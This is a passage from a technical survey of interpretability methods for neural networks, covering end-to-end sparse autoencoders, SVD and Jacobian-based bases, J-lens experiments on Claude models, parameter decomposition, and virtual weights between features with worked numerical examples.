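At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE and the TopK SAE reconstructed activations about equally well. The gradient SAE increased the model's prediction loss slightly less, mainly when many features were active, and this advantage also appeared in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 features active at a time, 34% of the gradient SAE's features never activated over five consecutive batches, compared with 43% of the TopK SAE's.

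The larger difference was in steering. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues used the model's final weight matrix to find the tokens that the writing direction points towards most. They added that direction to activations from arbitrary texts and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAE features as for TopK features, and unrelated tokens gained less. The most powerful features in the two SAEs were similar, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing. Three human raters found both sets of features about equally interpretable.

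This steering test favours features that write almost directly to the output. It chooses each feature's tokens by skipping the layers between layer 7 and the end, so a feature that works through those layers could strongly affect the output and still score poorly. Olmo and colleagues also leave open whether the advantage extends to behaviour more abstract than token choice.

Some of the gradient SAE's small improvement in loss may come from information about the next token. Cross-entropy depends on which token actually came next, so its gradient does too, and the gradient SAE, unlike the TopK SAE, used that gradient to choose its features. This dependence also makes the active features harder to interpret as a description of what the model had computed by that point in the text.

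### Testing the features from outside

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that pushing an activation along features from end-to-end training doesn't change the output more than pushing it along standard SAE features. A larger change might be expected if end-to-end training finds features that matter more to the output. They compared the three kinds of SAE from Braun and colleagues at layer 6, choosing ones with about 30 active features per token, and added the writing directions of features that weren't active in the text. KL-only features changed the output least. For small pushes, standard features changed it more than features trained with the later-activation loss, and the gap narrowed as the pushes grew.

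Lee and Heimersheim expected the opposite. They suspect KL-only features are spread more evenly over all directions, including many along which real activations rarely vary. They also note that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active features may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the output with the same number.

The test also measures sensitivity, because it adds each feature to texts where the feature is absent. A feature could be essential on the inputs that activate it but have little effect elsewhere. So the result doesn't contradict the savings that Braun and colleagues measured on real activations, but it is evidence against inferring from those savings that each feature strongly affects the output.

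An experiment by Lee and Heimersheim helps explain how KL-only SAEs can be so inaccurate and still preserve the output. They lengthened each reconstruction error without changing its direction. For standard SAEs, the output changed about as much as it did along random directions with the same covariance as real activations. For both end-to-end versions, it changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training had steered the errors into directions where they have little effect on the output up to a certain length.

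### A short finetune gets most of the benefit

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model twice and then backpropagates through its later layers. It also can't reuse stored activations, which standard training shuffles and shares among many SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training.

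His alternative was to train an SAE in the standard way and bring in the later layers only at the end, with the loss

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

He reset α for every batch to give the two terms equal weight, because their natural ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 across settings. This stage used the last 25 million of 500 million tokens and removed 20–50% of the loss that the SAE added to the model's predictions.

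On Gemma-2-2B, the short finetune took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features. It did worse with 20, where it hadn't finished converging. With 160, standard training alone was as good as full end-to-end training.

Karvonen also restricted how the SAE's weights could change, and a rank-2 adjustment still gave more than half of the improvement. Such an adjustment confines the changes in all the writing directions to one two-dimensional plane, and does the same for the reading directions. Much of the loss that end-to-end training removes must therefore come from something simple that the whole dictionary shares, and removing it doesn't require finding thousands of new features. Several other small corrections, such as a low-rank layer after the SAE, gave similar gains, but combining them added little.

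One of his checks shows the main objection clearly. Finetuning on KL alone gave almost the same loss on new text as finetuning on both terms, but a much larger reconstruction error. We therefore can't tell the two SAEs apart by their effect on the output, even though their activations differed a good deal.

Results were mixed on SAEBench, a collection of tests of whether SAE features are useful for specific tasks. For SAEs that use an L1 penalty, the finetune improved scores on RAVEL and on a test of whether single features match known concepts, but lowered scores on a test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, and scores rose on the spurious correlation test but fell on RAVEL.

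Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than the others on several tests, including RAVEL, although they added about as little loss. He suggests that unshuffled text may have harmed their training, or that they may represent the model's computation more faithfully in a form that doesn't raise their benchmark scores. Neither explanation has direct support yet. The result also provides little evidence about the later-activation loss, because his version computes squared error on activations at the SAE's own layer.

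A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), gives reason to doubt small differences on this benchmark in either direction. Researchers scored the same SAEs repeatedly as they trained, again on Gemma-2-2B, and some of the scores fell over time.

### The method since 2025

The short finetune is now a common option, often as a last step after ordinary training. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that it can also help transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, when they replace the layer. *ScopeSAE* (2026) includes a version that finetunes only the decoder. The reading directions are already fixed by then, so the later layers can influence only the writing directions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses KL-only SAEs as baselines and trains one of them on the model's predictions for tokens after the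 altered passage, which captures effects that predictions within the passage would miss.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs without running the later layers. It aims to make newly fitted linear readouts work about as well on the reconstruction as on the original activation. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't guarantee that the model's own frozen weights can use the reconstruction. If an SAE swapped two coordinates of every activation, a new readout could swap its weights to match, but the later layers' frozen weights would treat each coordinate as the other.

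Preserving the output is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with randomly initialised, frozen parts came close to fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence. Those SAEs learned from reconstruction alone, so the result doesn't test end-to-end training, but it shows that an SAE can score well on the quantity that end-to-end training optimises while many of its directions remain close to random.

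Braun and Lee Sharkey, who both worked on end-to-end SAEs, have since turned to decomposing the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into a sum of simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that each input would need only a few and the output would stay the same when any combination of the others was removed, including damaging combinations found by adversarial search. This is stricter than requiring the output to match once, because pieces that give the right output only when all the others are removed will fail.

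They also trained transcoders on the model's output for comparison. With matched objectives, the weight pieces were no longer more accurate at a given sparsity. But these transcoders had overfitted to the exact way they were inserted into the model during training, and did worse when they were inserted differently during evaluation. Their features were also less coherent than the weight pieces, according to a language-model judge, while those of transcoders trained layer by layer were about as coherent.

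Bushnaq and colleagues regard accurate outputs as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. Their stricter test, an adversarial search for harmful removals, is also limited because its result depends on how long the search runs. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

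## Computing directions from weight matrices and Jacobians

End-to-end SAEs and parameter decomposition each need their own training run. Researchers can also use linear algebra to compute directions directly from a trained network's weights. The simplest case uses a single weight matrix.

### One matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces. Applied to an activation x, the sum is

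Wx = σ₁(r₁·x)w₁ + σ₂(r₂·x)w₂ + …

Each piece projects the activation x onto a reading direction r, multiplies the result by a strength σ (the singular value), and writes it along an output direction w. The r's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the w's. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so r₁ is the input direction that W amplifies most. Input directions with a strength of zero make up the null space, and moving x along them leaves Wx unchanged.

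Suppose a matrix receives three coordinates and computes 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. It triples the length of any vector along (1,1,0), preserves the length of any vector along (1,−1,0), and maps (0,0,1) to zero. If x₁ measures sky and x₂ measures boats, the matrix amplifies each concept alone by √5, or about 2.24, but its top singular direction is an equal mixture of the two. SVD returns this mixture even though the concepts are perpendicular, because it chooses directions only by how much the matrix amplifies them.

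The null space is also specific to one matrix. In a transformer, every attention head and later layer reads from the same residual stream, so a direction that has no effect on one of them may still affect another.

### Attention heads in CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies SVD to CLIP, a model that places images and captions with similar content close together. In each attention head, the attention pattern determines which image patches the head takes information from, and the value-output matrix determines what information it moves. The pattern depends on the image, but the value-output matrix is fixed, so its SVD describes what the head can read and write on any input.

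The study covered the last four layers of a CLIP image network, which have 16 heads each and 64 singular directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. The residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so each head reads from at most 64 of them, although together the 16 heads in a layer could cover the whole space.

To name a direction, they projected it into the space CLIP shares with text and approximated it using a few entries from ConceptNet, a large list of words and phrases. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that capture what the approximation still lacks and that resemble those already chosen. One direction's phrases were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another's were "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The approximations are imperfect, but the model classified images almost as well with them in place of the last layer's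 original directions.

These names describe the directions that heads write to. The main experiments don't cover the reading directions, which show what parts of an incoming activation a head responds to. The naming step also skips any layers between the head and the output, which matters less for the last layer than for the three before it. The SVD needs no data, but the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* shows that the naming step uses an average over a dataset of images to correct for a known offset between image and text vectors. Gentile and colleagues' description of the method as data-free therefore doesn't hold for the naming step.

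Editing the directions provides the best evidence that they matter. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, which misleads a model that relies on the background. Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each direction's phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and then they set the strength of the highly rated directions to zero.

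| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing whole heads with an older activation-based method gave most of the same improvement, so the finer division added little here. Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling directions to suit a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. Suppressing directions related to unsafe content barely changed how often an unsafe text query retrieved the right safe image (29.3% before, 29.5% after), while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

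The Waterbirds experiment tests a large group of directions on real images. It doesn't show that each direction carries its named concept, and a high singular value wouldn't show that either. Gentile and colleagues note that a head's contribution also depends on its attention scores and on how well the inputs align with the reading direction.

A formula makes the second point exact. Because the output directions are perpendicular, the total variance of Wx is

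σ₁²·Var(r₁·x) + σ₂²·Var(r₂·x) + …

Suppose a matrix has strengths of 5 and 1, and real inputs have variances of 0.01 and 4 along the two corresponding reading directions. The first direction contributes 0.25 to the variance of the output and the second contributes 4. SVD still ranks the first direction higher because it uses only the strengths.

### Taking the geometry from the output matrix

SVD also depends on the units of the activations. Suppose the next layer computes x₁ + 2x₂, so its reading direction is (1, 2). If we store the second coordinate at ten times its size and divide its weight by ten, the network computes the same thing, but the reading direction becomes (1, 0.2). "Most amplified" and "perpendicular" are therefore defined only once we choose how to measure lengths and angles.

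Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a choice from the model's own output weights. In the last step of a language model, each token y has a vector γ(y), its row in the unembedding matrix, and its probability is proportional to

exp(γ(y)·h)

where h is the final activation. If we multiply every h by an invertible matrix A and every γ by the inverse of Aᵀ, all the probabilities stay the same. The model's behaviour therefore can't tell us whether two of its token vectors are perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

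They ask instead for a geometry in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. They call such concepts causally separable. Male/female and English/French are an example, since all four combinations exist (king, queen, roi, reine). Their causal inner product of two vectors a and b is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The result is unaffected by the change of coordinates above.

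For a small example, let the vocabulary be those four words. Suppose half the difference between the female and male words is (1,0), and half the difference between the French and English words is (1,1). The token vectors are then (2,1), (0,−1), (0,1) and (−2,−1), with

Cov(γ) = [2 1; 1 1] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

The ordinary dot product of (1,0) and (1,1) is 1, while their causal inner product is 0. The formula also gives a direction for steering. Adding (1,0) to h makes both the female words and the French words more likely. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹(1,0) = (1,−1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. The heartbeat example used the same numbers with the roles exchanged. Here the weights supply the reading directions, and the formula gives a direction to write along.

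The derivation assumes that each concept corresponds to one consistent direction among the token vectors, and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. It also assumes that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the scores on any two separable concepts are statistically independent. This last assumption is doubtful for real vocabularies, because they contain many word fragments and a random draw gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. Even if all three assumptions hold, they don't determine the scale of each concept, and Park, Choe and Veitch choose the scales that give the simple formula.

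In LLaMA-2 7B, separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. This is limited support, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. In the more informative steering tests, directions computed from the formula changed the intended concept and left separable ones largely unchanged.

All of this concerns the final activation, where only one matrix remains. Earlier activations also pass through nonlinear layers.

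### Averaging over a nonlinear network

For a small movement δ of an activation, the output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The squared size of the change is δᵀJᵀJδ. J differs from input to input, so one way to summarise the whole downstream network is to average over many inputs:

M = average of JᵀJ

The eigenvalues of M rank its eigenvectors by their average squared effect on the output. When the downstream network is a single matrix W, J equals W for every input, and these eigenvectors are the reading directions from the SVD. In the variance example, where the output was 3·u₂, M assigns 9 to u₂ and 0 to u₁, so the coordinate that PCA ranked last ranks first.

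Computing JᵀJ for each input before averaging preserves effects that change sign between inputs, which can cancel if J is averaged first. Suppose the output is 3·|u₂| and u₂ is positive on half the inputs and negative on the other half. The derivative with respect to u₂ is 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, so the average of J is 0, but the average of JᵀJ is 9.

M also measures logit changes that don't affect a classifier's predictions, such as adding the same number to every logit. To measure only changes in the predictions, we can put the matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ between Jᵀ and J, where p holds the class probabilities. Then ½δᵀJᵀFJδ approximates the KL divergence caused by a movement δ, but only if the movement is small. In the previous section's two-class example, the reconstruction (2, 1.5) of the activation (3, 0.5) caused a divergence of 0.24 nats, while this formula gives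 0.14.

A more basic limit is that M determines a ranked set of subspaces and leaves the individual concepts open. Return to the red square, where later layers read colour along c and shape along s. If they read both with strength 3, then

M = 9(ccᵀ + ssᵀ)

and (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 give exactly the same M. Nothing in it favours "red" and "square" over "red square" and "red rather than square".

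Unequal strengths would single out particular eigenvectors, but these match the directions the network reads only if those directions are perpendicular. Suppose the next layer reads (1,0) and (1,1)/√2 with equal strength. The leading eigenvector of M lies halfway between them, 22.5 degrees from each, and the other eigenvector is perpendicular to it, so neither is a direction the layer reads. M also has at most as many independent eigenvectors as the layer has dimensions, so they can't identify more features than that.

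### The Local Interaction Basis

Like SVD, M ignores how much real activations vary along a direction. Combining M with the covariance of the activations addresses this. The table shows this combination for the running example, including the third coordinate from the first section, which is zero on every real input but has a weight of 5.

| Coordinate | Variance | Squared weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
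| u₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| u₃ | 0 | 25 | 0 |

PCA puts u₁ first, the weights put u₃ first, and only the product puts u₂ first.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built a full method on this idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time:

1. Run PCA on the layer's activations, drop the directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
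2. In these new coordinates, average JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian to the next layer's basis.
3. Use the eigenvectors as the layer's new basis. Drop those with almost no effect and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The first step removes u₃ and the later steps remove u₁. Aligning each layer's basis with the singular vectors of the Jacobian to the next layer is also meant to leave few connections between features in neighbouring layers, which would make the network's computation easier to follow.

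In a modular addition network and a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the basis isolated features that mattered more to the computation and had fewer connections than PCA's features. In language models, it did not substantially improve interpretability or sparsity. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form doesn't suit large language models. One likely reason is that the basis can't contain more features than dimensions, while language models appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions.

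### J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid both the ambiguity of M and its limit on the number of directions by letting the vocabulary choose the directions. They start from an average Jacobian for each layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average Jacobian J_ℓ measures how a small change to the layer-ℓ activation at one token position affects the final activations at that position and all later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives W_U·J_ℓ. Each row of this product, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the layer-ℓ activations that belongs to one token. Projecting an activation onto the vector for "spider" estimates how strongly that activation, in an average context, disposes the model to say "spider" now or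 later.

The derivation uses all the later layers, since the derivatives pass through them. But it averages J, whereas M averages JᵀJ, so if a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it in the other half, its effect cancels out. Gurnee and colleagues want this because they are looking for a general disposition to say a word, separate from whatever use one context makes of the concept. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a separate matrix for each input to a model such as Llama 3.2 3B by holding parts of the computation fixed while taking derivatives. The matrix reproduces the output exactly, but only for that input.

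There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole activation space. J-space is therefore restricted to sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with positive coefficients. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so a method that ranks directions by variance would miss most of that part.

#### The causal tests

Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. At intermediate layers, the J-lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

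Across 50 questions of this kind, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" vector might have worked only because it already contained some "8", so a further test swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model first works out the animal and then the number of legs.

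Another test used directions found without the J-lens. For each concept, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that involved it and subtracted an average over other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped concepts along each. One task asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other used two-step questions like the spider question.

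| Swap along | Named the new item (among the top five outputs) | Gave the new answer (top output) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the averaged vector's variance in the first task and about 10–15% in the second. When Gurnee and colleagues also fixed the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's effect on the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%. Most of that effect therefore went through J-space later in the network.

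In the first task, they rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling roughly quadruples it, while the remainder hardly changes. The 59% and 5% therefore measure each part's effect at the same length, not its share of the original vector's effect. The test that holds J-space fixed avoids this problem and is better evidence.

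Gurnee and colleagues point out that some of the success also comes from how they chose the J-lens vectors. They selected the vectors for their effect on the words a model outputs, so swapping two of them should change the output word. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the model can answer them without outputting the swapped concept.

#### What J-space leaves out

Other experiments show that the later layers use a good deal of information outside J-space. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, its J-lens readout included "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so only some of its computations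 used the concept that appeared in the J-lens.

Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding answers in a text. J-space is thus a set of directions that matter for certain tasks, and the model may rely on many other directions in its activations.

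We can see what the intermediate layers contribute by comparing the J-lens with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier activations. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. Removing a J-lens vector for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens vector, and swaps using J-lens vectors succeeded more often. The logit lens also gave mostly unreadable results in earlier layers, though Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same content as the J-lens in later ones. The comparison is fairly clean because both methods use the same vocabulary and need no labelled examples, and the results favour including the intermediate layers.

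The J-lens outperformed the logit lens even when computed from as few as ten passages. It also outperformed the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens trained to predict the model's output from earlier activations. The tuned lens is much better at predicting the next word, but it tends to show the final answer early and miss the steps that lead to it.

J-lens vectors are average gradients, which makes them reading directions. Steering uses them as writing directions, so it can change other concepts too. Swapping two concepts corrects only for the overlap between those two. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped country names, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 attempts gave the expected answer, and 101 did when they doubled the size of the change. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens before the swap. Overlap with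 other concepts may explain some of the failures, as may concepts that have no single token to represent them.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Like SVD, parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that read one direction and write another:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece reads from direction v and writes to direction u. SVD requires the reading directions to be perpendicular, so it can't return more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions, so it needs another way to choose among the many possible sums. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) choose the sum in which each input needs the fewest pieces.

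A small helper network estimates how important piece c is for the current input x, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

with r_c drawn at random between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 gets a random strength, so the output has to stay the same however much of it is removed. The loss adds up three requirements:

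- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between W and the sum of its pieces, which should be zero.
- **Reconstruction:** the difference between the original output and the output with the random strengths, measured once with all the layers changed together and once with each layer changed alone.
- **Minimality:** the sum of g_cᵖ over all pieces, for some positive power p, which rewards needing few of them.

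In the red-square example, processing a blue square requires the piece that reads s but not the one that reads red, so if colour and shape have separate pieces, those that don't apply to an input can be switched off. A piece that read the mixture c + s would have to stay on for red circles and blue squares as well. Minimality can thus settle a choice that M leaves open, but only with data in which colour and shape vary separately. If every red object in the training set were a square, nothing would penalise a piece for "red square".

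The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. One of these networks represents five features in two dimensions using five mechanisms, but SVD can return at most two pieces. The method also needed less compute and was less sensitive to its settings than an earlier version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which split the whole network's weights into components at once.

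Its use on language models is recent. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) adapted the method to transformers and located pieces in GPT-2 small for concepts such as golf and basketball. The four-layer language model in the previous section had a more complete decomposition. GPT-2 small, the larger of the two models, has 124 million parameters, so the approach is untested at anything like the scale of the Claude models in the J-space experiments.

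In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether the pieces learned by a trained decomposition reflect the model's computation or the decomposition's own objective. This question doesn't arise for an SVD, which is computed rather than trained. For a trained decomposition, the answer may depend on the helper network, because a piece it wrongly marks as important stays on, and nothing tests whether the input needed that piece.

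### Single weights in sparse networks

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the question by studying weight-sparse transformers, which need no decomposition. Training forces most of the weights in these networks to be exactly zero. In the layers they studied, each remaining weight connects a single neuron to a single coordinate of the residual stream, so the network's own axes are plausible candidates for meaningful directions.

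To find out when each weight matters, they set that weight alone to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. They scored each function by restoring the weight only at the places the function identified and measuring how much of the lost performance came back. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only at the other places.

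Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only at the places a function predicts lowers the loss to 2.001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. The function's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

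The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, about 98% zero | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
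| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models share an architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is the best estimate of what sparsity contributes. The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models matches none of these columns. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed.

One weight in the code model mattered almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and their functions separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Describing the neuron's activity as "detects digits" would leave out this division, which is visible only in the weights.

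Switching between four language models to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the networks stayed the same. The functions also look only at a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning, or to something much earlier in the text, would fail the test even if it had a simple role. Even when a function passes, we learn from it when a weight matters but not what the weight computes there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present the percentages as evidence that these weights are identifiable units, and hope to apply the same test to ordinary dense models once someone finds a suitable basis for those models' weights.

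## Reading a feature's role from its outgoing weights

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Those texts show when the feature is active, but not necessarily what it does. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs. It mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". To find an effect like this, we have to follow the feature's writing direction forward to the output and to the later features that read it.

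### Direct effects and virtual weights

A feature with writing direction d and activity a adds a·d to the residual stream. As in the previous section, the unembedding matrix has a row γ(y) for each token y. If nothing between the feature and the output alters the addition, then apart from a final rescaling, the logit of y changes by

a · (γ(y)·d)

The product γ(y)·d is the feature's direct effect on y. Ranking the vocabulary by this product gives the feature's top output tokens. This is the logit lens applied to a feature instead of a whole activation, and it has the same weakness in earlier layers.

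A feature can also act on other features. The virtual weight from feature i to a later feature j is

V_ij = d_i · e_j

where e_j is the reading direction of feature j. If feature i writes along (1, 0) and feature j reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6. When feature i has an activity of 5, it adds 3 to the input of feature j, which becomes active if its total input passes its threshold.

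*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computes virtual weights between the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads at one layer and helps replace the output of the MLP (the block of neurons) in that layer and all later ones. Here, d_i is the sum of feature i's writing directions for the layers before feature j's layer. Because the features replace the neurons, the direct path between two features contains no nonlinear neurons.

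The virtual weight covers only the direct path between two features. A feature can also influence a later one through attention heads, whose patterns depend on the prompt, or by activating other features in between. Most of *Circuit Tracing* therefore concerns attribution graphs, which trace all these routes for one prompt at a time. Virtual weights have the advantage of being the same for every prompt, so a single list of them could describe a feature's general role.

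### Interference

Unrelated directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.032 (1/√1,000). About 0.16% of these dot products fall beyond ±0.1, or 3.2 standard deviations from zero, so among a million random unit vectors, about 1,600 would have a dot product that large with a given vector. If a feature had one useful connection with a weight of 0.12, roughly 150 of the million accidental ones would be larger in magnitude.

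Trained features aren't random, but they have the same problem of sharing too few dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study it in small networks that have to copy a set of features through a narrow layer. With three features and two dimensions, for example, a network can space the directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

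If the network reads each feature along the same direction it writes that feature, the virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is 1, and the weight to the copy of any other feature is −0.5. The task needs no connection between different features, so the −0.5 weights are interference.

When only one feature is active, the interference does no harm, because the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When two features are active, their copies receive 0.5 each instead of 1. The damage depends on which features occur together, so there is little pressure during training to remove a large accidental weight between two features that never do. Olah and colleagues saw signs of this in a network with two sets of features, where features from one set never occurred with features from the other. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them,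 and some were very large and negative.

In one of the simpler networks, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, comparing two copies trained from different random seeds showed which weights were interference. The useful weights were large in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, produced useful weights and interference weights of similar sizes, so ignoring small weights would discard some useful ones and keep some interference.

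Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the network's loss. Both are impractical for large models, because a transcoder with ten million features has around 100 trillion pairs of features to check. Olah and colleagues also note that interference is a real property of the network, and mention a hypothesis that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. They think alignment research can probably set interference aside, but aren't fully convinced.

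### Reweighting by coactivation

Ameisen and colleagues met the problem in an 18-layer language model. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. To filter the list, they introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_ij = (E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the source and target features, and E is an average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, with each token weighted by the target's activity. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero.

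Suppose a source feature has an activity of 4 on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and each of three targets has an activity of 5 whenever it is active.

| Target | Tokens where active | Tokens shared with source | Virtual weight | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |

The virtual weights rank A first, although the connection to A never affects anything in this text. TWERA removes that connection. But it also ranks C above B, even though the weight to C is half the weight to B, because C is always active alongside the source.

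TWERA therefore depends on activations as well as weights. Two features for different football topics could be active together because the same articles mention both, and a small accidental weight between them would then get a high score. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the measure did more than remove large interference weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that using activations makes the results depend on the dataset.

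TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a source feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so the score is zero no matter how negative the virtual weight is. TWERA misses influence through attention too, because V_ij doesn't include it.

Even so, the reordered list for the game-name feature was much easier to interpret. It kept connections to another game-name feature and to one about ultimate frisbee, and dropped many connections to unrelated features.

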